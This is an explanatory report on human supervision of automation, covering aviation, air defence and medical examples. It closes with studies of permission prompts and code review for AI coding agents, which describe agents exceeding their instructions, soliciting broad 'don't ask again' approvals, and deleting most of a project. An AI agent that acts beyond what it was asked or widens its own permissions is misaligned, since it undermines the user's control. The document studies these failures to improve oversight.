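| Catches the error after one minute | The dose stays at 2 | The dose stays at 2 | The patient gets one minute of the higher dose |
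| Catches the error after five minutes | The dose stays at 2 | The patient gets three minutes of the higher dose | The patient gets five minutes of the higher dose |

If a busy nurse doesn't respond, the patient is protected only if the system has to wait for consent. But if the reading had been correct, waiting would have left the patient without insulin they needed. As at Cali, requiring consent also gives no protection if the nurse approves the change without checking it.

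In this example, a timed veto is barely safer than exception, because an extra 2 units an hour for two minutes comes to less than 0.07 units. The harm depends mainly on whether the nurse discovers the error within the next hour or so. For an action that nobody can reverse, such as firing a missile, those two minutes would be the only protection. Designers should therefore work out how much harm an error does before a person could realistically reverse it.

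They can also estimate how many delays consent causes for each error it prevents. Suppose the computer makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and the nurse checks 70 per cent of them within two minutes and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones checked. If proposals take effect after two minutes unless vetoed, 15 wrong ones take effect unchecked and the nurse misses another seven, for a total of 22. If proposals wait for consent, the nurse eventually checks all of them and misses ten wrong ones. Consent therefore prevents 12 errors but delays 285 correct proposals by more than two minutes, or about 24 for each error prevented.

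That advantage depends on the nurse checking the late proposals as carefully as the others. If a growing list of requests led the nurse to approve them faster, and the overall detection rate fell from 80 to 56 per cent, requiring consent would let through as many errors as the veto and still cause the delays.

### What pilots prefer and how drone operators performed

In Olson and Sarter's 1998 survey, airline pilots generally preferred management by consent, but shifted towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high. This is understandably appealing to a busy pilot, because a request for approval adds to their work. But pilots are also least likely to notice an error under these conditions, as the later simulator experiment found for time pressure. Because the survey covered only what pilots would find acceptable, it can't show under which arrangement they catch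 more errors.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the arrangements directly in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked by hand, under consent and under exception, with decision aids that were right 95 or 100 per cent of the time. They performed clearly better under consent than under either of the other arrangements. The effects on workload and trust were less consistent, and depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the aid.

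This evidence is modest, because there were only six people for each level of reliability. It suggests that a request for approval can be a useful prompt and not just a burden, at least for someone watching no more than four machines. A supervisor of 40 drones would get far more requests and might start approving them without reading them.

### The right moment to step in

Under exception, the supervisor has to make an extra decision about whether the situation is bad enough to interrupt, whereas under consent the machine prompts the supervisor at a definite moment. Dekker and Woods studied this decision by having four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher act out incidents under the proposed free-flight rules.

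In one incident, an aircraft that had just reported starting to climb lost its radio near the point where two streams of traffic crossed. Its altitude reporting had also failed. One controller suggested taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but the others thought that would be unmanageable. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have overwhelmed the controllers with messages. Controlling only the nearest few aircraft would have mixed two sets of rules in the same airspace. They could have sent a general warning, but they didn't know what the silent aircraft would do. In the end one controller asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't have all the parameters.

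Dekker and Woods conclude that early intervention is hard to justify, because there isn't enough evidence yet and it disrupts traffic that may have been safe. Late intervention is easier to justify but leaves little time to solve the problem. The participants in this exercise had no strict time limit, so time pressure didn't cause the difficulty, but a real deadline would have added to it. Supervisors of newly automated steel plants had similar trouble in the 1970s. They often let faults grow because they couldn't tell how their actions would interfere with the machine's own corrections.

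Experience may not teach controllers much about when to step in. A controller who steps in late and has a close call will probably step in earlier next time. But when early intervention works, nothing goes wrong, so the controller never finds out whether it was necessary and may gradually go back to waiting.

An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone has to decide when it should sound. If the threshold is low, the alarm will go off for situations that would have resolved themselves, and if it is high, the supervisor will have to take over in the middle of a crisis. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine instead report continuously on how hard it is working to keep things under control, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before having to take over.

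A near-disaster off San Francisco shows why this would help. According to Olson, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost an engine at high altitude, and the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level as the aircraft slowed. The crew could not easily see how much force it was applying. When they switched it off, the force needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them, and they lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. Under management by exception, a machine that compensates for a growing problem without showing it gives its supervisor the least warning when the situation is worst.

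### One minute in a Patriot battery

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a battery of the American Patriot air and missile defence system shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The soldiers requested the electronic reply that identifies friendly aircraft but received none. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they chose to do so.

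The investigators found that the soldiers had followed the rules for self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on false alarms. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

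Strictly speaking, the system waited for consent, because the soldiers themselves decided to fire. Patriot also had an automatic mode, in which it would fire unless the crew stopped it. Using that mode wouldn't have given these soldiers better evidence. A longer look at the flight path or a fuller picture of the airspace would have been most likely to expose the error, but they had learned not to wait for the first and lacked the equipment for the second.

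Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low rate of false classifications could lead to a fatal error. The task force called for operators to have more involvement and control.

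*Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (Cummings, 2004) makes a broader case for human involvement. Time pressure makes people more likely to accept a computer's solution without looking for evidence against it. Cummings still argues against giving the machine more authority over urgent decisions in air traffic control and military command, because conditions there change in ways designers can't fully predict and no decision aid can be perfectly reliable. The Tornado case supports the point about unpredictable conditions, but it also shows that a person with the final say needs some way to discover that the machine is wrong.

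### Choosing when time is short

If the supervisor has enough time to form a judgement, most of the evidence favours withholding the advice until they have done so, especially when a missed error would do serious harm. If there are only a couple of seconds, showing the advice first at least leaves all of that time for testing it against the evidence. The designer can also combine the two, for example by asking for an independent judgement only on the riskiest proposals. Showing advice only on request is a less reliable way to keep judgements independent, because people tend to ask for it more when hurried, as Boussemart and colleagues found with missile planners.

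The case for consent depends on how much harm waiting does. Suppose a share *p* of proposals is wrong, a check catches a share *d* of these, and each error that takes effect does harm *H*. Waiting for a check prevents an average harm of *d* × *p* × *H* per proposal. If each minute of delay to a correct proposal does harm *W*, then waiting *t* minutes costs an average of (1 − *p*) × *W* × *t*. Leaving aside false rejections, the longest wait worth accepting is therefore

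*t* = (*d* × *p* × *H*) / ((1 − *p*) × *W*).

The fewer errors a check catches, the less delay it justifies. If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, checks catch 80 per cent of them, and an error does 100 times as much harm as a minute's delay, it is worth waiting up to about 4.2 minutes for a check. If hurried checks catch only 40 per cent, the limit drops to 2.1 minutes.

The formula assumes that every minute of waiting does the same harm, which is often untrue. For the Patriot crew, waiting would have done almost no harm at first, but if the missile had been real, waiting too long would have killed them. In such cases, the supervisor needs to know the last safe moment to act and should be free to keep looking until then. Since a countdown tends to make people hurry, training should include cases where the evidence changes near the end.

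A timed veto makes sense when a short delay is safe but unlimited waiting would be dangerous. Opening a proposal should pause the clock, up to a safe maximum, so the machine doesn't act halfway through a check. If any window long enough for a check would be unsafe, the veto won't provide real supervision, and the machine has to be reliable enough without it.

Management by exception suits actions that are urgent and easy to reverse. One machine can use different arrangements for different actions, depending on which mistake is worse. An insulin pump might lower the dose by itself, because an hour with too little insulin usually does limited harm. It might wait for a nurse before raising the dose, because too much insulin can leave a patient unconscious.

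## Making machine errors noticeable

Whether the machine waits for consent or acts at once, the supervisor can catch an error only by noticing some sign of it, which is often already on the display. In the insulin example, suppose the proposal to double the dose fills the middle of the nurse's screen, above a large "Approve" button. The note that the blood came from an arm with a drip in it is on the laboratory page, in the same small type as forty other results. The system holds the information the nurse needs to reject the dose, but a nurse with only ten seconds will probably read just the proposal.

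The evidence is on a separate page, so the nurse has to suspect a problem before looking there. The page is cluttered, and nothing moved or changed colour when the note arrived. The proposal is far more prominent than the one fact that contradicts it.

### Why pilots miss the green box

Autopilot mode changes are the best-studied example of visible information that people miss. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, steering and climbing or descending. Short codes on the main flight display show which are active, and when a mode changes, a green box briefly surrounds the new code. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of these changes.

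Many missed changes do no harm because the aircraft goes on doing what the pilots want, but others matter. In 2007 a Boeing 737 crew were turning to an assigned heading when another aircraft's wake turbulence switched them out of the mode guiding the turn. Neither pilot noticed that they had turned past the heading until a controller corrected them, and they ended up about 70 degrees off course. In a simulator experiment reported in 1995, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. The display showed each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

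A box that suddenly appears on a display often doesn't attract the eye. An experiment by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter, described in Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, helps to explain why. People detected significantly fewer sudden signals when the background was moving and contained objects of a similar colour, as is usual on modern flight displays. Nikolic, Orr and Sarter followed this up in 2004 by varying the clutter, the layout and the salience of simulated mode changes.

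*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) describes a model of noticing in which the eye moves twice a second. The eye is more likely to go to places that stand out, places where the person expects something to happen, and places where missing something would have serious consequences. It is less likely to go to places that take effort to reach. If it hasn't landed on the signal within 7.5 seconds, or about 15 glances, the model counts a miss. The model's predictions correlated at above 0.95 with the results of the 2004 experiment, but the researchers had chosen its settings to fit those results.

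They then tried the model on data pooled from 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Its predictions for six conditions correlated at 0.73 with the share of events that pilots missed, which is respectable for such a mixed collection of studies. Pilots missed 32 per cent of the events on average. They missed 50 per cent of events outside the window if the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23 per cent if they had already had one. They missed 41 per cent of events on the instruments in both cases.

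Some of these studies used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the route ahead as a path for the pilot to follow. Pilots with this display missed 55 per cent of the first unexpected events outside the window, compared with 33 per cent for pilots without it. The display guided them so well that they looked at it instead of out of the window. A prominent, well-presented machine proposal could draw a supervisor's attention away from the actual situation in the same way.

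The model also gives a rough estimate of the effect of workload. It predicted that a pilot who had to monitor a display of nearby traffic would miss a surprise outside the window 52 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent of the time when also dealing with an engine failure, which the researchers represented by narrowing the pilot's attention. These figures are predictions for a single pilot, not observations.

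A designer can't do much about expectation, because a supervisor who rarely encounters an error won't expect one. Salience and effort are easier to change. The note about the drip would take almost no effort to find if it were next to the proposed dose.

### Signals that don't depend on where people look

Supervisors can notice a touch signal even when they are looking elsewhere. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment in which Sklar and Sarter had 21 flight instructors watch for mode changes in a simulator. A third of them had only the usual visual signals and noticed 83 per cent of the changes. The rest wore a small vibrating device on the wrist, with or without the visual signals, and noticed nearly all the changes. They also responded faster, in one case in about two seconds instead of five.

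Sarter reports that the advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest. That is useful because visual signals are weakest at those times. But each group had only seven pilots. The pilots also knew that detecting mode changes was part of the task, which may be why even the visual group did better than the pilots in Boeing's research.

Vibration has practical limits too. Pilots sometimes didn't feel a vibration on the wrist when they were using that arm for something else, and a shaking cockpit could mask it. Vibration also carries very little information. Sklar and Sarter signalled two kinds of mode change by vibrating either the inner or the outer wrist, and pilots confused them in only 7 of 168 cases. But vibration can't explain what is wrong with a drug dose, for example, so the supervisor still has to look at a screen to find out.

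Visual signals can be made stronger, but this can interfere with other work. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of drawing a controller's attention to an aircraft. Colour was less effective than movement, even when the colour was animated. Three designs produced no misses: a pulsating box, concentric circles around the aircraft, and a change in the opacity of the background. The last two were intrusive and interfered with the controllers' main task, so the pulsating box looks like the best compromise.

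Another approach is to put the signal where the supervisor is already looking. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019) tested a display that moved the green border from the mode code to the airspeed, altitude or heading that the new mode affected. The 20 participants had better awareness of the situation with this display. The evidence included eye movements, pupil size and ratings of mental demand, so it doesn't show how many more changes pilots would catch.

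All these signals depend on the computer detecting an event. It can always detect a change in its own mode, but it can seldom detect its own mistakes. For mistakes, the designer can either show the machine's reasoning and let the supervisor judge it, or build an alert that flags proposals likely to be wrong.

### Showing the machine's reasons

Transparency means displaying the machine's reasons, assumptions or expected outcomes alongside its proposal. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found that it didn't make up for having 12 seconds to decide instead of 25. Participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on each of a series of missions, accepting or rejecting a computer's recommendation.

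With a more transparent display, participants used the advice more accurately, trusted it more and found the system easier to use. They felt their workload was higher under the shorter time limit, and the transparent display didn't reduce it. The display helped under both time limits, but a hurried supervisor has less time to read the reasons it gives.

In a related experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between vehicles with advice from a computer. The best choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions along the route, such as rain. The computer's advice was right 75 per cent of the time. The plain display showed how much weight the computer gave to each factor. The transparent display also showed which vehicle the computer rated better on each factor and how it had adjusted the scores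 for the conditions.

With the transparent display, students accepted more of the correct advice and made their correct decisions faster, but they rejected no more of the wrong advice. The gains in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment also came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In both cases people became more inclined to agree with the machine, so transparency improved joint accuracy mainly by reducing how often they rejected correct advice. An organisation that appoints a supervisor to stop errors needs that supervisor to catch more of the wrong advice.

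How the errors appeared on the screen may be part of the reason. If the computer overlooked some rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. To catch this, a student had to find the symbol on the map and notice that it had no counterpart in the graph. The rest of the graph looked like a careful case for the recommended vehicle.

People may also treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay a small financial penalty to verify the computer's advice with a calculator. Those with the more transparent display verified less, and their decisions were no more accurate. When a decision carried more risk, people verified more and were more likely to reject wrong advice.

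The machine's reliability also matters. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared a more reliable aid with a less reliable one. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one, perhaps because they expected the more reliable aid to be right and didn't look closely at its reasons. Most machines that organisations use are meant to be very reliable, so transparency may not help people catch the errors these machines make.

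Other studies are more favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people reroute a convoy with the help of a software agent. Seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent, but adding information that made the situation ambiguous brought the complacency back. In a second experiment, where people could also see information about the alternative route, the agent's reasons made little difference. Supervisors may need facts about the alternatives as much as an explanation of the machine's reasoning.

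### Confidence ratings, choice and reminders

A machine that rates its own confidence could show a busy supervisor which proposals to check. Half of the 131 students saw such a rating with each piece of advice. They knew that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. Overall, they did no better than the students who saw no ratings.

Participants did use the ratings. When the computer was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft, found that confidence information reduced automation bias. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Advice that is right 60 per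 cent of the time is harder to use, because it needs checking but is still more likely to be right than wrong.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants choose when to see the machine's reasons, which could reduce the time spent reading them. Participants were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They opened the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but no more often when more was at stake. Always showing the fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate in these experiments, although an analysis that pooled the team's studies found that it improved accuracy.

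In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the machine was inappropriate got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message had no effect on accuracy either.

Averages can also hide differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that a more transparent display improved accuracy only for people who were better at controlling their attention. A designer who tests a display on a few keen volunteers may therefore overestimate how much it will help everyone else.

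### Alerts when errors are rare

An alert can cut the number of proposals that a supervisor has to check, but when errors are rare, most alerts will be false. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, and an alert flags 90 per cent of the wrong proposals and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would flag 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 15 per cent of the alerts would be right.

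In general, if a share *p* of proposals is wrong and the alert flags a share *h* of the wrong ones and *f* of the correct ones, the share of alerts that are right is

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Correct proposals are so common that even a small *f* produces many false alerts. In this example, *f* would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half of the alerts to be right.

The designer can usually reduce false alerts by making the alert less sensitive, but then it misses more errors. The table compares the original setting with a stricter one that flags 60 per cent of errors and 0.5 per cent of correct proposals. Its figures are for a hypothetical supervisor who checks only flagged proposals and recognises 80 per cent of the errors among them.

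| Setting | Alerts per 1,000 proposals | Share of alerts that are right | Errors caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 58.5 | 15% | 7.2 |
| Strict | 11 | 55% | 4.8 |
| No alert, every proposal checked | – | – | 8 |

Most of the sensitive alert's warnings are false, but it lets the supervisor catch 7.2 errors with fewer than 60 checks, while checking all 1,000 proposals would catch 8. Most of the strict alert's warnings are correct, but it misses more than half of the errors. It is the better choice only if false alarms lead the supervisor to ignore more than a third of the sensitive alert's warnings.

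Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* tested whether false alerts lead busy people to ignore alerts, a concern often illustrated by the boy who cried wolf. Student pilots did a tracking task, similar to flying, while an imperfect alert helped them watch for aircraft conflicts. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with fewer alerts, but their tracking improved. The researchers concluded that some extra false alarms were justified, because an alert that tended to miss conflicts hurt performance.

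In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts about possible aircraft conflicts from real air traffic control, 45 per cent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off.

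These controllers could see the traffic for themselves, so they could probably tell quickly whether an alert was true. A nurse who has to open three pages to investigate each alert has much more reason to ignore them. The controllers' alerts were also right more than half the time, rather than 15 per cent of the time. False alarms don't necessarily make people ignore true ones, but a designer shouldn't assume that supervisors will put up with any number of them. The safest course is to make each alert quick to check, for example by showing "sample taken from arm with glucose drip" instead of "possible dosing error".

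Graded alerts, which distinguish a possible problem from a probable or certain one, might also help people decide what to interrupt. Sarter reports that they work better than on-off alarms under heavy workload. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding a third alert level to a two-level system.

### An alert that told operators to wait

Removing an alert doesn't always make people miss more problems. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 participants monitored simulated fleets of three to nine automated vehicles through video feeds and could call in a remote driver when a vehicle seemed stuck. Each feed had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, a text message giving the reason, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after ten seconds.

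Near the end of each 15-minute session, one vehicle stopped for much longer than ten seconds without its border changing. Participants intervened significantly more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

Bogg and Birrell's explanation is that people feel a strong urge to act when a vehicle sits still, and that the alert reassured them that the system had detected the stop. The colour's meaning supports this, because participants had learned that amber meant the vehicle had stopped but would probably move again soon, which gave them a reason to wait. Without the alert, the border presumably stayed green, the colour for a vehicle that hadn't stopped, while the video showed a stationary one. Participants could reasonably have taken this contradiction for a fault.

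The text messages influenced participants even more. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle asked for help, and did not intervene 94 per cent of the time when it didn't ask. Most vehicles that didn't ask were fine, so the second figure doesn't show how often participants would have left a stuck vehicle waiting. Each participant saw only four stops without the amber border, always late in a session, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

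Still, the experiment shows that a status light can discourage intervention as well as prompt it. If the light shows "probably fine" whenever the machine fails to detect its own error, the supervisor is worse off than with no light. Designers should ask users what they think each colour means and what they conclude when that colour doesn't appear.

### Showing what has changed

A system can make some errors visible by showing what changed, without an alert that has to detect which changes are mistakes. If a flight computer deletes the altitude limits when a pilot changes the landing runway, it has both the old plan and the new one, so it can show every difference before the pilot presses execute. Programmers already review software changes this way.

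For the crew who changed from runway 25L to 24R, the display might look like this:

| | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| **You asked for** | | |
| Landing runway | 25L | 24R |
| **Also changed** | | |
| Altitude limit at next point | At or above 14,000 feet | **None** |
| Later altitude limits on the arrival | In force | **None** |

The deletion now appears as a line of text next to the change the pilots asked for, with the word "None" where a limit used to be. The pilots don't have to remember the old limits, and they can restore one or ask the controller whether it still applies.

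The display should give unrequested changes the most prominent position, and list them first on a small screen, because the pilots don't expect them. Small changes should be prominent too. For example, the display should spell out that "at 9,000 feet" has become "at or above 9,000 feet" instead of just adding an A to 9000.

A long list would bring back the clutter. Changing a runway also alters arrival times, fuel estimates and distances, and pilots would soon stop reading a display that listed thirty such changes. The designer can collapse routine recalculations into a single line and show in full any change that removes a limit, a safeguard or something the pilot entered by hand. The trade-off is the same as with alerts, because each harmless difference listed makes the pilots less likely to read the next one.

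Comparing plans wouldn't expose every error. If the machine does less than the supervisor expects, the comparison won't show the missing change, so the display should also mark any request that the machine hasn't carried out. If the instruction is wrong, the display will accurately show the machine following it. At Cali, a line reading "Next point: Romeo, 132 miles east-northeast" might have caught the pilots' attention, but only because it gave the beacon's full name and direction instead of the letter they had typed.

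A map can show some differences between plans better than a list. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing has presented a design for a future autopilot that includes a "preview line" for targets the pilot enters and replaces mode names with descriptions of what the aircraft will do, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". A preview would make a turn in the wrong direction obvious, but a deleted altitude limit is probably easier to see in a list. Olson and Sarter compared text with graphics for data link messages, but not for differences between plans, so a designer would need to test both with pilots who have only a few seconds to look.

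## Reviewing the work of AI agents

People who supervise AI agents also need to see what the agent has changed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. Developers use agents to write software, and other people have started using them for email, travel and shopping. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns two chances to catch an error, when the agent asks for permission to act and when it has finished.

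### What a permission prompt shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a careful reader can approve a harmful command, because the prompt shows the command but not its effects on the computer's files. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to build a program, and the agent asks to run "cargo build", a standard command for doing so. The developer can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again. If one of the program's components is malicious, the command also runs a hidden script that reads the developer's secret login key.

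An approval can also cover much more than the supervisor has read. The agent's commands run with the user's privileges, so they can usually access any file the user can. Approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code is in that script. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to replace a single word in a file and wrapped the edit in a long line of error handling. It then offered not to ask again about "sed -i", the command for editing a file in place. Accepting that offer would have allowed any edit of that kind.

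In these cases the machine does more than the supervisor expects, the kind of error that the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were most likely to miss.

### How often prompts come

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Zhong and colleagues counted the approval prompts from four coding agents on 112 small tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Codex averaged 0.4 prompts per task, Claude Code 0.9, GitHub's Copilot 1.3 and Google's Gemini 2.2. Normal use would produce more prompts, because the test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, and a real task can involve hundreds of operations.

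If a session produced 200 prompts and the developer spent 15 seconds on each, reading them would take 50 minutes. The developer also couldn't leave the agent to work alone, since it stops at every prompt. With several agents running at once, their prompts would form a queue like the one in the earlier example.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, because a careful supervisor would approve about as many if nearly all the requests were harmless. To measure the detection rate, Anthropic would need to know how often users approve requests that they should refuse.

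Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62 per cent of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). So in most of the 105 cases, there was no prompt in which the user could have missed a warning. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted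 90 per cent of the project.

The reports can't show how often such damage happens, because people post about lost files but rarely about the prompts they refused or the many sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Defects that pass the checks

Supervisors can also miss errors when they review finished work, even if they put effort into it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the check didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

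Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required check, but in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests exposed the defect. Participants then recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed the other two defects by other routes.)

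One task shows why a generic check isn't enough. The program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges. The agent's version gave the right total for ordinary charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total came to zero, but choosing that test requires first thinking about what could be wrong.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Participants chose how long to spend, and fixing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that extra time improves detection. But a time budget based only on the tasks where they missed the defect, about six minutes each, would probably be too short for someone who found one.

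Experiencing failure seemed to help participants fix silent defects. They fixed 28 per cent before seeing their results for the first three tasks and 51 per cent afterwards. They also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the apparently rapid drop in alertness could be due to chance.

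### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Someone who reviews an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

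Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and answering a prompt demand different things. A code reviewer looks at a finished product, usually with the changes marked, and can come back to it later, while someone answering a prompt has to predict what an action will do in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected marked-up changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including commands that delete things. Having something concrete to look at may help, or these developers may be more careful in general.

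Knowing about the dangers didn't make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. It can be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless action at a glance, and the survey can't separate those approvals from ones that deserved a closer look.

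### What people say about time pressure

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 42 per cent said they sometimes skipped or cut back on reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. On permission prompts, which were a separate question, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

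Some interviewees blamed deadlines. One described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved prompts without much thought when rushing to finish. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

These accounts are believable, and they fit the earlier experiments with pilots and luggage screeners. But they are self-reports, and air traffic controllers misjudged their own awareness when they were only monitoring. None of these studies of AI agents varied how much time people had or how much other work they were doing, so they can't show how much time pressure or workload lowers the detection rate. Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the code had a defect and whether it was visible, Zhong and colleagues collected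 reports, and the others asked people about their habits. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people read less closely as prompts pile up, but leave this for others to test.

An experiment that compared ways of giving permission comes a little closer, because it varied the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

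One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged. The third group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| How people gave permission | Average prompts | Average time spent | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
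| Approving only flagged actions | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Writing rules first | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules | 40% |

Cutting the number of prompts didn't make people block more actions. The model had flagged all seven excess actions, so a person had approved every one that the second group let through. However, 18 prompts in under two and a half minutes can't produce the fatigue of a working day. The groups also differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of workload.

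People may also have noticed that an action went beyond the agent's instructions and approved it anyway. In each group, at least 84 per cent of those asked let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because the call seemed helpful. The percentages therefore measure how strictly people held the agent to its instructions, which isn't quite the same as a detection rate.

### Ways to save the supervisor's attention

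Designers have several alternatives to asking about every action. The table compares them for a session in which an agent takes 200 actions.

| Approach | What the supervisor reads | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 200 prompts | Effects that the prompt doesn't show, and anything approved out of habit |
| Approve a plan once | One plan | Departures from the plan, and side effects |
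| Prompt only for risky actions | Perhaps 20 prompts | Risky actions that the system classes as routine |
| Automated review | Few prompts or none | Actions that are harmful for reasons the reviewing model doesn't know |
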